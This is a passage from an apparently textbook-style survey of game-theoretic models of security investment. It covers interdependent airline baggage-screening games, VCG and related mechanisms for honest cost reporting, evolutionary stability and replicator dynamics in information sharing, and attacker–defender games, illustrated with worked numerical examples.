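If airline 3 refuses to protect, airlines 1 and 2 should each refuse whatever the other does, because 85 is above 75. If airline 3 protects, they should each protect whatever the other does, because 85 is below 95. (Heal and Kunreuther print 90 instead of 95 because they left out the even split at that step, but the conclusion is the same.) Airline 3's decision therefore determines which choice is dominant for the other two.

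Airlines 1 and 2 could pay airline 3 to protect and still come out ahead. Each loses about 359 on average when nobody protects and would pay 85 when everybody does, so together they could offer airline 3 up to about 547. They would need a contract, since each would prefer the other to pay.

If airline 2's cost were 97, airline 1 would protect itself once airline 3 did, but airline 2 would do so only after both of the others had. Heal and Kunreuther call this a cascade.

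Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, trace both effects to a property called increasing differences, which means that each player who switches to an action makes the same switch more rewarding for the others. They prove that in a game with this property, if "all protect" and "none protect" are both equilibria, some group can tip everyone else. The theorem does not guarantee that this group is small. It may include every player but one, and at c = 95 it was seven airlines out of ten. Their result about which firms form the smallest such group is more useful to a regulator. If each firm affects all the others equally, and by an amount that does not depend on who else protects, the group consists of the firms that impose the largest risks on others.

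Ranking firms this way is harder when each one deals with different partners, so Kearns and Ortiz simulated the game with real transfer patterns in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*. They used 35,362 flight reservations made on one day in August 2002, involving 122 airlines, and treated passenger transfers between airlines as bag transfers. Each simulated airline started with a random level of investment and adjusted it step by step to lower its own cost. The smaller airlines quickly settled on full protection, while the largest, which receive many transferred bags, settled on none. When Kearns and Ortiz fixed the three largest at full protection, all the others came to protect as well, whatever their starting level of investment.

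Kearns and Ortiz used real data on transfers but had none on the direct risk or the cost of screening, so they assumed a direct risk of 0.01 and a cost of 0.009 times the loss. These values put every airline's cost at 90% of its direct expected loss, which corresponds to c = 90 in the running example. Refusing is then not dominant for any airline, and an airline protects as soon as the risk from its partners falls below 10%. If the cost were above 100% of the direct expected loss, refusing would be dominant for every airline, and persuading three of them to screen would not change what the others do.

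The same paper describes a quick algorithm for finding an equilibrium in such games. It first checks whether "all protect" or "none protect" is an equilibrium. If neither is, some players must have a dominant strategy, so the algorithm fixes their choices and repeats the check on the smaller game among the remaining players. Its running time grows with the square of the number of players. The next section covers a population version of the game, in which protection spreads or dies out depending on its payoff.

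### Making protection dominant

An authority that wants every airline to protect can fine an airline t for not protecting. Protecting is least attractive to an airline when its partner refuses, so the fine makes protecting strictly dominant if t > c − p(1 − q)L. In the running example, the fine must exceed 15 at c = 95 and 40 at c = 120. A fine exactly at the threshold makes protecting only weakly dominant, because the airline is indifferent if its partner refuses. A subsidy of the same size for protecting has the same effect on the choice.

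For ten airlines the figures are slightly lower, about 13.3 and 38.3. For ten computers they are about 81.6 and 106.6, so the fine has to cover almost the whole cost of protection.

A smaller payment would make "both protect" an equilibrium. None is needed at c = 95, and just over 20 is enough at c = 120. Paying a further 15 at c = 95, or 20 (pqL again) at c = 120, makes the outcome independent of what each airline expects of the other. The extra is smaller at c = 95 because that cost is already below the level at which "both protect" stops being an equilibrium.

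A fine that works raises no money because nobody pays it, whereas subsidising both airlines when protection costs c = 95 costs the authority just over 30. The authority can halve this by subsidising only one airline. Once that airline is certain to protect, the other gains by paying 95 to avoid an average loss of 100.

A conditional promise costs the authority even less. Suppose it offers 16 to any airline that protects while its partner does not. That airline then pays 279 net instead of 295, which is less than the 280 it would lose by not protecting. Protecting is now dominant, so both airlines protect and the authority pays nothing. This works only if the airlines believe the promise and the authority can see who has protected. At c = 120 the authority cannot avoid paying, because even an airline with a protected partner needs just over 20 to protect.

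Liability would be neater in principle. If an airline had to pay for the losses it passed on, not protecting would cost it 300 next to a protected partner and 280 next to an unprotected one. Protecting would cost only c, since the partner would pay for the damage from any bomb it passed on. So protecting would be dominant whenever c was below 280, exactly the range in which both airlines gain if both protect. But Kunreuther and Heal knew of no court that had held one firm liable to another for failing to invest in protection, and it is hard to establish whose bag caused an explosion.

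Ordinary insurance does not fix the problem either, because an insurer pays for its own client's losses whoever caused them. A single insurer that covered every airline would have a reason to reward each one for protection that prevented losses at other airlines.

Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, could require members to screen all bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that did not. An airline that accepts no unscreened bags faces no risk from its partners, so its threshold returns to 100. Protecting is then dominant at c = 95, but at c = 120 it is dominant only if an airline that did not screen would lose more than 20 in transfer business. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress required American airlines to screen all checked bags for bombs.

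### Making honesty dominant

To set any of these payments, the authority must know what protection costs. Often only the defenders know, and they have a reason to exaggerate. A subsidy of c − 80 would lead an airline whose true cost is 95 to report 120.

Suppose one of three devices in a wireless network has to run an intrusion detection system for all three, which drains its battery. This costs Ann's device 2, Bob's 5 and Carol's 7, and each owner knows only their own cost. If the network asks for volunteers, or picks whoever reports the lowest cost without paying them, everyone overstates their cost. If it pays the lowest bidder the amount they bid, Ann will bid as high as she can while still winning, so she has to guess Bob's bid.

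The solution is to give the job to the owner who reports the lowest cost and to pay them the second-lowest report. Ann gets the job, receives 5 and gains 3. Honesty is a dominant strategy for each owner:

- Ann cannot raise her pay, because Bob's report sets it. Any report below 5 gives her the same result, and a report above 5 loses her the job and the gain of 3.
- If Bob reports less than 2, he gets the job, receives 2 and loses 3. Any other report leaves him with nothing gained or lost.
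- Carol would lose 5 by underbidding Ann.

The same reasoning holds whatever the others report. An owner's report determines only whether they get the job, and an honest report gets it for them exactly when the pay exceeds their cost. The dominance is weak, since many dishonest reports do equally well. It also applies only to owners acting alone. If Bob agrees to report 7, Ann receives 7 instead of 5, and the two can share the extra 2.

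This is an example of a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Such a mechanism chooses the plan that is best for the whole group according to the members' reports. It then pays each member the benefit that everyone else gets from the plan, minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. Each member ends up with the group's total benefit minus an amount they cannot influence, so they do best by reporting honestly, which helps the group choose the best plan. In the common version, the amount subtracted is what the others would have got without that member. Without Ann, the others would bear a cost of 5, and with her they bear none, so she receives 5. Bob and Carol make no difference to anyone else, so they receive nothing.

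*Mechanism design-based secure leader election model for intrusion detection in MANET* (Mohammed, Otrok and colleagues, 2011) uses this idea to choose which devices do the monitoring in a mobile ad hoc network, a group of wireless devices that communicate directly with one another, without fixed equipment. The network lasts longest if the devices with the most energy left do the monitoring, but selfish owners can avoid the work by understating how much energy their device has left. The paper's scheme rewards the chosen devices with reputation instead of money and calculates the reward by the VCG rule, which makes honest reporting a dominant strategy. The paper also proposes local elections, because flooding the whole network with messages to collect reports would use much of the energy the scheme is meant to save.

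Rewarding devices with reputation requires no budget, but it works only if reputation brings the owner something of value. A hijacked device is a more serious problem, because the argument for honesty assumes that the owner cares only about cost and reward. An intruder may want to be the monitor regardless of the reward. It can win the election by reporting a cost of zero and then ignore the attacks it is supposed to detect. The payment rule discourages laziness, but the network also needs a separate check on whether the elected device does its job.

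### Who pays, and who stays in

In the three-device example, Ann receives 5 for work that costs her 2. Suppose Bob and Carol fund this payment equally, at 2.50 each. Bob's report then affects how much he pays. If he reports 2.10 instead of his true cost of 5, Ann still does the job and he pays only 1.05, so honest reporting is no longer dominant for him. Charges fixed in advance would keep honest reporting dominant, but their total would equal Ann's payment only by chance.

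Economists call a scheme budget balanced if the payments add up to zero, and weakly balanced if they leave no deficit. Voluntary participation means that each member does better by staying in the scheme than by being the only one to leave. This condition is unusually hard to meet in security, because someone who leaves still benefits from the others' protection.

Parinaz Naghizadeh and Mingyan Liu studied two schemes that can bring about the best total investment. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) presents one of them, which they later called the Externality mechanism. Each firm proposes a security investment for every firm, along with prices. The scheme averages the proposed investments and sets taxes that always add up to zero. In equilibrium, each firm pays in proportion to the benefit it gets from the others' investments.

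Every Nash equilibrium of this scheme produces the investments that minimise the group's total cost, but the scheme does not give firms a dominant strategy. The outcome is an average of the firms' proposals, so a firm that wants a particular result has to know what the others are proposing before it can choose its own. Naghizadeh and Liu suggest that firms could reach the equilibrium by adjusting to each other over repeated rounds, but they leave open whether and when that process would converge.

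Naghizadeh and Liu's other scheme is the Pivotal mechanism, a version of the VCG rule, which *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) compares with the first. VCG mechanisms make honesty a dominant strategy, but that guarantee is harder to maintain in the version that keeps everyone in the scheme. To set a firm's payment, the designer has to work out how the others would fare if the firm left, which depends on how much the firm would then invest, and so on its costs. If the designer has to ask the firm for those costs, the payment depends on the firm's own report. Naghizadeh and Liu avoid this by assuming that everyone's costs are known. Under that assumption, each firm does best to invest the right amount given that the others do.

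A small case of a model they use shows how the two schemes fail. Ten firms share a network, and each loses e^(−X) on average, where X is their total effort and a unit of effort costs 1. Left alone, the firms make no effort and each loses 1. The best total effort is ln 10, about 2.30. If one firm leaves, the best total effort for the other nine is ln 9, about 2.20, and the firm that left makes no effort.

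| | Total effort | Average cost to each member | Cost to the firm outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No scheme** | 0 | 1 | |
| **All ten take part** | 2.30 | 0.330 | |
| **One leaves** | 2.20 | 0.355 | 0.111 |

The Externality mechanism leaves each firm with a cost of 0.330, which is a third of what it would lose without any scheme but three times what it would lose if it left. The Pivotal mechanism keeps the firms in by paying each of them about 0.225 (if they share the effort equally), which produces a deficit of about 2.25. Any scheme that reaches the best total effort and keeps all ten firms needs at least about 2.19 in outside funding, because each firm must receive on average at least 0.219 to make staying as good as leaving.

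Naghizadeh and Liu had already noticed in 2013 that a firm might prefer to stay out of their first scheme. The range of costs in their example would require that firm to invest a negative amount, but the conclusion holds when the firm relies on the others' effort, as it does here.

The 2015 paper proves that no system of taxes can guarantee the best investment, voluntary participation and no deficit in every security game. One proof uses a star-shaped network, in which the central firm's security protects everyone and each outer firm's security helps only itself and the centre. The best plan is for only the centre to invest. But an outer firm that leaves loses very little, because the centre still invests almost as much for the others. The outer firms therefore will not pay enough to compensate the centre.

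The other proof uses networks in which an attacker gets in through the least protected member. Naghizadeh and Liu replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, which becomes more accurate as a parameter ρ increases, and find that a deficit is unavoidable with more than 2(e/2)^ρ firms. That means at least three firms when ρ = 1 and at least 44 when ρ = 10, so the proof requires a larger network as the model gets closer to a true weakest link.

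The theorem shows that no scheme works in every case, but Naghizadeh and Liu found cases in which one does. Both schemes can keep every firm in without a deficit if each firm's safety depends more on the others' effort than on its own, and a firm that left would have to start investing for itself. The firms are then in effect investing in each other's safety in exchange for the same. In another simulated case, eight firms depended mostly on their own effort and two depended almost entirely on the others'. The Pivotal mechanism ran a surplus because the two dependent firms were willing to pay the eight to invest more. When Naghizadeh and Liu made the two firms less dependent, so that they could leave and still invest nothing, the surplus turned into a deficit.

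## Testing whether a strategy can be displaced within one population

When protection costs 95, the airline game has two equilibria, and the definition of an equilibrium gives no way to choose between them. Evolutionary game theorists replace the two airlines, which reason about each other, with a large population whose members meet in random pairs. Each member has a habit of either protecting or refusing, and habits that earn more become more common. The theorists then work out which habits would last if a few members tried something else.

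### Maynard Smith's conditions and the invasion barrier

Write E(s, t) for the average payoff of a player who uses strategy s against a player who uses t. The definition applies to symmetric games, in which all players have the same strategies to choose from and their payoffs depend only on the strategies, not on who uses them. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if it meets two conditions against every other strategy t, including mixed ones:

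- **Equilibrium condition:** E(s, s) ≥ E(t, s). Newcomers do no better against the incumbents than the incumbents do against each other.
- **Stability condition:** if E(s, s) = E(t, s), then E(s, t) > E(t, t). Newcomers who do equally well against the incumbents do worse against each other than the incumbents do against them.

While newcomers are rare, almost every encounter is with an incumbent, so the equilibrium condition, which compares payoffs against incumbents, usually determines whether the incumbent strategy can be displaced. Encounters with newcomers matter only when both strategies earn the same payoff against incumbents.

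Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, gives an equivalent definition that makes the size of the invasion explicit. Suppose a share ε of the population switches from s to t. Then s is an ESS if, for every t, the incumbents still earn more than the newcomers whenever ε is small enough:

(1 − ε)E(s, s) + εE(s, t) > (1 − ε)E(t, s) + εE(t, t)

An ESS earns more than a rival strategy as long as the rival's share of the population stays below a threshold, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) call the invasion barrier in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. In the airline game at c = 95, protecting is an ESS with a barrier of 25% against refusers, and refusing is an ESS with a barrier of 75% against protectors. The two ESS conditions guarantee only that the barrier is above zero, so strategies with barriers of 0.1% and 75% both satisfy them. A regulator therefore needs the size of the barrier to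 judge how well a desirable strategy would resist displacement.

### Replicator dynamics

The ESS is a test of one state of the population. Replicator dynamics describe how the population moves between states. A strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. If there are only two strategies, A and B, and A has share x, this becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(payoff of A − payoff of B).

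In biology, the equation describes animals that leave more offspring when they do well. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that imitation leads to the same equation. Suppose each player occasionally compares their payoff with that of a random player and, if the other did better, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Players of A and B compare payoffs at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), which gives the first part of the formula, and the payoff difference gives the rest.

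Let x be the share of airlines that protect. With the costs from the two-airline game, protecting is better on average by 80 + 20x − c. If c = 95, protecting is better by 1 at x = 0.8, so it slowly spreads, and worse by 1 at x = 0.7, so it slowly disappears.

A rest point is a state in which the shares do not change. It is asymptotically stable if the population stays close to it after a small disturbance and eventually returns. Hofbauer and Sigmund set out how these ideas relate to the Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric game, a strict Nash equilibrium is always an ESS, an ESS is always an asymptotically stable rest point, such a rest point is always a Nash equilibrium, and a Nash equilibrium is always a rest point. None of these implications holds in reverse:

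- If every airline protects at c = 120, the population is at a rest point, because there is no refuser to copy. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because any airline would save 20 by refusing.
- If 75% protect at c = 95, both choices cost the same, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But one more protector makes protecting the better choice, and the population moves further away.
- A stable mixture, such as the monitoring example below, is an ESS but not a strict Nash equilibrium, because a single player loses nothing by switching.
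- With three or more strategies, a rest point can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS. The basic replicator equation tracks only pure strategies, whereas an ESS must also withstand newcomers who mix.

There may also be no ESS. Sandholm's example is rock-paper-scissors when losing subtracts more from a player's payoff than winning adds. The only equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and newcomers who always play one move can invade it. Under replicator dynamics, the population then swings between states in which nearly everyone plays the same move, and the swings grow wider.

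### The test for two strategies

Testing a game with only two strategies, A and B, takes just two comparisons, one to find which strategy earns more against A and another to find which earns more against B.

| Better against A | Better against B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | A takes over |
| B | B | B takes over |
| A | B | A or B takes over, depending on the starting shares |
| B | A | A and B coexist in fixed shares |

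The top two rows are the same outcome with the names swapped, so there are three outcomes in all, leaving aside ties. Where neither strategy takes over from every start, the two earn the same when A's share is

x* = [E(B, B) − E(A, B)] / [E(A, A) − E(B, A) + E(B, B) − E(A, B)].

This share is a threshold if each strategy does better against itself, and the stable mixture if each does better against the other.

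At c = 120, refusing is strictly dominant, so refusers always have lower costs than protectors and their share grows from any starting point. If 99% of airlines protect at first, a protector pays about 122 and a refuser about 102. Each airline lowers its own cost by switching to refusing, but as they all switch, the average cost rises from about 122 to 280. At c = 70, protecting spreads instead, even from a few protectors, and the average cost falls.

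Firms that could warn each other about attacks face a similar problem. In the model from *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016), a firm that discloses its security information helps the others protect themselves but may lose business to competitors. If the firms play once, the only Nash equilibrium is for none of them to disclose.

Replicator dynamics eliminate every strategy that iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies removes, as long as all strategies are present at the start. Players therefore abandon the strategies that perfectly rational players would rule out, without having to reason about them. Hofbauer and Sigmund warn that this may not hold if the chance of switching strategies is not proportional to the payoff difference. A strategy dominated only by a mixture of others, such as target C in one version of the patrol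 example, can then survive.

**Either strategy can take over.** At c = 95, an airline saves 5 by matching a protector and 15 by matching a refuser, so protection spreads only if more than 15/(5 + 15) = 75% of airlines already protect. In the two-player game, 75% was how confident an airline had to be that its partner would protect, while here it is a share of the population. If 70% protect, a regulator could use a temporary subsidy to push the share past 75%, and protection would keep spreading after the subsidy ended. At c = 120, the airlines would go back to refusing.

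Two strategies can both survive in a population when each is the better reply to the other. Suppose devices on a network meet in random pairs, and one monitor is enough to protect both. Protection adds 10 to each device's payoff, and monitoring lowers a device's payoff by 4. A monitor gets 6 whatever its partner does, while a device that does not monitor gets 10 if its partner does and 0 otherwise. Each device therefore does better by choosing the opposite of its partner's strategy. If a share x of devices monitors, the two strategies earn the same when 10x = 6. At that point, 60% of devices monitor and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs have no monitor.

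This mixture passes Maynard Smith's test only through the stability condition, because every strategy earns 6 against it and the equilibrium condition is therefore a tie. Newcomers who never monitor earn 0 against each other, while the incumbents earn 3.6 against them. Newcomers who always monitor earn 6 against each other, while the incumbents earn 7.6 against them. If newcomers monitor with probability y, the incumbents' advantage against them is 10(y − 0.6)², which is positive for every y except 0.6. The incumbents do better however large the newcomers' share of the population is, so the invasion barrier is 100%.

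The 60% can mean that three devices in five always monitor or that each device monitors three-fifths of the time. Either way the average payoff is 6, the same as if every device always monitored, because the damage to unwatched pairs cancels the savings from monitoring less. The average payoff is highest, at 6.4, with 80% monitoring, which leaves 4% of pairs unwatched. A payment of 2 to each monitor, funded by an equal charge on all devices, would raise monitoring to that level.

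A rule for dividing the work does even better. If the device with the lower serial number in each pair monitors, every pair has exactly one monitor and the average payoff is 8. Devices that follow this rule can invade a population that monitors at random 60% of the time. Rule-followers and incumbents both earn 6 against incumbents, but against rule-followers, other rule-followers earn 8 and incumbents earn only 5.6. The 60% mixture is therefore stable only if the devices in a pair cannot use a difference such as serial number to tell their roles apart.

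### Firms deciding whether to join an exchange

In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Framework for Cyber-threat Information Sharing*, Tosh, Sengupta and colleagues model firms that decide whether to join a cybersecurity information exchange, where members tell each other about breaches and fixes. Each firm earns *a* log(1 + *I*) from its own security investment *I*, where *a* converts security into money. When two members interact, sharing multiplies this benefit by *S* > 1. A member also bears a cost *x* for the effort and reputational damage of sharing, and pays the exchange a fee *c*. A member that meets an outsider bears both costs and gains nothing from sharing, while the outsider keeps the benefit of its own investment.

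If a share α of firms belong, joining is better than staying out by

α(S − 1)a log(1 + I) − x − c.

This game has the same form as the airline game. Staying out is always the better reply to an outsider if x + c is positive, and joining may be the better reply to a member. If two members gain 10 each from sharing with each other and sharing costs 2, joining is better only when members make up more than (2 + c)/10 of the population, so a higher fee c raises the threshold.

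| Fee | Membership needed | Share of firms that can leave at once before a full exchange unravels |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (a subsidy) | none | any |
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 90% | 10% |
| 9 | joining never pays | |

Tosh and colleagues recommend that the exchange pay firms to join at first and charge them once membership has passed the threshold. In the example, the exchange must pay more than 2 to attract the first members, can stop paying once 20% belong, and can charge up to 3 when half belong. Tosh's 2016 doctoral dissertation, *Market Based Models for CYBersecurity information EXchange (CYBEX)*, turns this into an algorithm that adjusts the fee to the number of members.

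The advice is sound within the model, but the table shows a risk that an exchange would miss if it looked only at revenue. A full exchange can charge 7 and keep every member, but it would collapse if slightly more than a tenth of them left, for example after a leak. At a fee of 3, it could lose nearly half without collapsing. An exchange that wants to last should charge well below the most its members would pay.

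The assumption that outsiders gain nothing is more doubtful. *Risk Management Using Cyber-Threat Information Sharing and Cyber-Insurance* (Tosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2017) lists free-riding among the reasons firms hesitate to share, but its payoffs leave it out. Suppose an outsider gets half the value of sharing, 5, whenever it meets a member, because warnings leak or the members' fixes become public. At a fee of 3, the net gain from joining is then 5α − 5, which is never positive, so the exchange fails however many firms belong at the start. The plan to subsidise first and charge later therefore depends on the exchange keeping its information from non-members. The paper proposes relaxing three other assumptions: that all firms invest the same amount, that sharing has a simple fixed cost, and that members share truthfully.

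In the simulations by Tosh, Sengupta and colleagues, 100 firms learn from their own results instead of copying others. Each firm has a probability of joining. After each stage, it compares its average payoff from the choice it just made with its overall average payoff, and changes the probability by 0.07 times the difference. The simulations ran for 500 stages, which would take 125 years for a firm that reviewed its membership every quarter. Even if the process settles much sooner, it needs decisions that come up far more often than contract renewals.

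### Devices deciding whether to help detect an intruder

*Incentive Mechanism for Cooperative Intrusion Detection* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes a setting in which decisions come up often. A device in a mobile ad hoc network detects weak evidence of an intrusion and asks its neighbours to check for it too. Helping drains a neighbour's battery and may reveal its location, so most neighbours have an incentive to refuse.

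The device requesting help offers a budget of virtual credits and pays out a fraction equal to its helpers' combined detection rate. It accepts helpers in rounds, and those who join in the same round split that round's payment equally. Earlier rounds pay at least as much per helper as later ones, which discourages waiting to see what others do. A helper's payoff is its payment minus a privacy cost. Helpers change their pseudonyms at the same moment, so the privacy cost falls as more of them take part, because each is harder to track. A device that refuses to help gets a payoff of 0.

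More helpers mean a smaller payment for each but also a lower privacy cost. The ESS is for all to help, for none to help, or for each to help with a certain probability, depending on the budget, the cost of a pseudonym and the number of neighbours. When Guo and colleagues simulated a given budget, the population reached the same probability from every starting point they tried. The probability rose with the budget and fell as pseudonyms became more expensive. They recommend that each device compute the ESS from the announced budget and help with that probability.

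A mixed ESS gives a device little reason to follow the recommendation. Refusing earns 0, so at any stable mixture helping must also earn 0 on average after subtracting the privacy cost. The budget provides detection for the network but leaves the helpers no better off than if they had refused. They gain only if the budget is large enough that everyone helps.

Guo and colleagues also tested the scheme by simulating phones' choices at the recorded positions of 1,792 taxis in three areas of Beijing during one hour in August 2015, assuming that each taxi carried a passenger with a smartphone. In the densest area, where each phone began with ten pseudonyms, their scheme completed 3,478 detection tasks. A population of entirely selfless phones completed 3,158, and one with 70% selfless phones completed 2,622. Phones in the scheme can spend their credits on new pseudonyms, whereas selfless phones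 stop helping when theirs run out. The scheme's advantage over the selfless phones therefore reflects the value of being able to buy more pseudonyms at least as much as the value of the ESS.

### Do firms and security teams fit the assumptions?

An ESS predicts behaviour only if many similar players meet repeatedly and adopt strategies that work. A firm in an evolutionary model needs to know only how well it and others are doing, whereas players in most of the models that Collins and colleagues reviewed know each other's payoffs. The analyst still has to estimate the payoffs to find the ESS.

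Security losses are large and rare, so it is hard to see which airlines are doing well. Suppose each round lasts a year and every airline but one pays c = 95 for protection. The refuser loses 1000 one year in ten, but in the other nine it loses nothing and appears to have saved 95. Airlines that copy whoever did better last year will usually copy the refuser, so refusing will spread even though it costs more on average.

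Imitation in proportion to the payoff difference, the rule behind the replicator equation, avoids this mistake. The pull towards refusing is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 and the pull towards protecting is 0.1 × 905 = 90.5, so protection is favoured by 5, the true difference in average cost. This works only if an airline hears about a competitor's disaster and reacts to it about nine and a half times as strongly as to a competitor's ordinary saving. Firms that hide their breaches to protect their reputations remove the evidence that would persuade others to protect themselves.

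The test also fits small groups badly. At c = 95, a large population of protecting airlines can withstand nearly 25% refusers. With only four airlines, paired at random, a single refuser makes refusing cheaper for each of the other three, at 160 against about 162. A country may have only a few large airlines, banks or power companies, and one company's decision can then lead all the others to switch.

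Firms also differ from one another. An airline whose screening costs 95 learns little from the success of one whose screening costs 70, and copying that airline may be a mistake. Phones that run the same software are much more similar, as are employees of one company who decide whether to report suspicious emails. These cases are more promising for the theory, since the decisions recur often and colleagues can see what others do. But phone makers usually choose how their phones behave, so evolution matters there only if owners can change the software and copy changes that save battery.

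Finally, the basic model pairs strangers, but firms often deal with the same partners for years. A firm can then choose to share information only with partners who shared last time, which punishes those who take without giving. But this conditional sharing is not an ESS either. In a population that practises it, firms that share unconditionally behave the same way and do equally well, so their numbers can grow. Once there are enough of them, a firm that never shares can profit from the information they share.

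## Evolutionary stability when attackers and defenders are separate populations

Maynard Smith's two conditions for an evolutionarily stable strategy assume a single population whose members all choose from the same strategies. Intruders, however, copy other intruders, and network operators copy other operators, since an operator has no use for an intruder's methods. The conditions are much harder to meet when opponents always have different roles, as they do in nearly all games between attackers and defenders.

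### Selten's theorem

In *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978, published in a journal in 1980), the economist Reinhard Selten proved that a strategy in an asymmetric conflict is evolutionarily stable only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium, which means a mixed strategy is never evolutionarily stable.

Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, gives a short proof that a strategy is evolutionarily stable in this setting exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. A strategy is a pair, one part for attacking and one for defending, and chance assigns the roles. This makes the game symmetric, so the usual stability conditions apply. Suppose another way of defending does exactly as well against the incumbents' way of attacking, and newcomers adopt it while attacking as the incumbents do. A defending newcomer faces the same style of attack from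 incumbents and newcomers, so newcomers and incumbents earn the same against both. Stability would require the incumbents to do strictly better against newcomers, so one equally good alternative is enough to disqualify a strategy. A strict equilibrium has no such alternative and is therefore stable.

Every action that a mixed equilibrium uses earns the same, so a mixed equilibrium always has an equally good alternative.

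In the monitoring game, the 60% mixture was stable because newcomers did worse than the incumbents when they met other newcomers. In the alarm game, defenders don't meet other defenders, so newcomers don't face that penalty. The theorem also explains why the mixture stopped being stable once the devices could tell their roles apart by serial number. Having the higher-numbered device monitor would have been just as stable as having the lower-numbered one do so. Geritz points out that the difference between the players need not relate to their strength, as long as both recognise it.

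The theorem assumes that players affect only those in the other role. Cressman and Apaloo (2016) explain in their handbook chapter *Evolutionary Game Theory* that mixed ESSs become possible when players in the same role also affect each other, as intruders do when they compete for the same victims.

### The alarm game goes in circles

Suppose the alarm game is at its equilibrium, with alarms five times in six and attacks one time in five, and a tenth of the defenders start to raise the alarm every time. They get the same −1 payoff as other defenders, so selection does not remove them. But the overall alarm rate is now 85%, which makes the expected payoff from attacking negative, and attacks become rarer. Staying silent then gives defenders a higher payoff than raising the alarm, so the alarm rate falls below 5/6 and the expected payoff from attacking becomes positive again.

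With p as the share of defenders who raise the alarm and q as the share of attackers who attack, the replicator equations are

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(5q − 1) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(5 − 6p).

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that p⁵(1 − p)q(1 − q)⁴ stays constant. This quantity is largest at the equilibrium, so populations that start anywhere else never reach it and instead move around it in a closed loop. If half the defenders raise the alarm and 20% of attackers attack at the start, the alarm rate swings between 50% and 98% for ever, and the attack rate between 2% and 57%.

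*Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996) gives a more general reason, which holds for any number of actions. The dynamics of games between two populations preserve volume, under a suitable measure. A set of starting points may stretch and bend as it moves, but its volume can't shrink, so the set can't converge to an interior point.

The averages of p and q over a full loop still equal their equilibrium values. The logarithm of p/(1 − p) changes at the rate 5q − 1 and returns to its starting value after a full loop, so 5q − 1 must average zero and q must average 1/5. The same argument gives an average of 5/6 for p. *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation* proves that time averages also converge to the equilibrium in games with more actions, provided that no action's share approaches zero.

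In this game, the share of encounters in which an attack meets an alarm also averages 1/6 over a full loop, which is the product of the two equilibrium shares (5/6 × 1/5). The mix of false alarms, detected attacks and undetected attacks therefore averages to its equilibrium value over a loop, and so do the payoffs. An operator could use these figures to set a budget for several years, but not to predict the next month. Near the equilibrium a loop takes about 7.7 units of time, and attacks that fall to 2% during part of a loop will rise again.

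How much of this carries over to real imitation? The closed loops belong to the replicator equation, and small changes to the rule of learning break them:

- If both populations adjust at the same moment in steps of 0.5 time units, small swings grow by about 8% at each step. Hofbauer therefore warns against the usual numerical solvers, and lets the two populations take turns instead, which removes the error.
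- If players look at two or more others before copying, the loops spiral inwards and the population does reach the equilibrium, as Hofbauer and Sigmund report. The same happens if players switch to the best reply instead of copying.
- Crowding also pulls the population in. Suppose each attack earns less as attacks become common, so that its advantage is 5 − 6p − q. The rest point moves to an alarm rate of 80% with 20% attacking, and swings around it halve about every 8.7 units of time.

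A population can still reach a strategy that is not an ESS. Payoffs alone do not push newcomers out, and whether the population settles depends on how its members learn.

### The Jacobian test

A Jacobian matrix lists how much each population's rate of change responds to a small change in each share. A small disturbance near a rest point dies out if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts, and grows if any has a positive real part. With two actions on each side, the test is short enough to do by hand.

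Let x be the share of defenders who defend and y the share of attackers who attack. Let f(y) be how much better defending pays than not defending, and g(x) how much better attacking pays than not attacking. The equations are dx/dt = x(1 − x)f(y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)g(x), and the Jacobian is

| | change in x | change in y |
|---|---|---|
| **rate of x** | (1 − 2x)f(y) | x(1 − x)f′ |
| **rate of y** | y(1 − y)g′ | (1 − 2y)g(x) |

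where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g.

At a corner, where each population uses one action, the off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero, so its two eigenvalues are the changes in payoff that a defender and an attacker would get by switching actions. Both are negative exactly when the corner is a strict Nash equilibrium, so the Jacobian test and Selten's condition are equivalent at corners.

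At an interior rest point, f and g are zero, so the diagonal entries vanish instead. The eigenvalues are plus and minus the square root of x(1 − x)y(1 − y)f′g′, so they can't both be negative. If the slopes have the same sign, the eigenvalues are real and the point is a saddle, which attracts the population from some directions and repels it in others. If the slopes have opposite signs, the eigenvalues are imaginary and the point is a centre, which the population circles. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, draws the same distinction from payoff differences, without a matrix.

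In the alarm game, more attacks make alarms more worthwhile (slope 5) and more alarms make attacks less worthwhile (slope −6), so the equilibrium is a centre. The equilibrium is a saddle in a game where two groups of airlines exchange bags only with each other and protection costs 95. Each group's advantage from protecting is 20 times the other group's share of protectors, minus 15, so both slopes are 20. At the equilibrium, 75% of each group protects, and almost any disturbance sends both groups towards full protection or both towards none.

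### A hundred thousand attack–defence games

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2025), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity*, used this method to study which outcome is most likely when the payoffs are unknown. In their model, the defender loses an asset worth w if an attack succeeds. Defending costs c_d and brings a benefit b_d if no breach occurs. Attacking costs c_a and brings b_a if it succeeds. A defence stops an attack with probability v. With no penalties for attackers, the payoffs are as follows, with the defender's first:

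| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 0, 0 | −w, b_a − c_a |
| **Defence** | b_d − c_d, 0 | vb_d − (1 − v)w − c_d, (1 − v)b_a − c_a |

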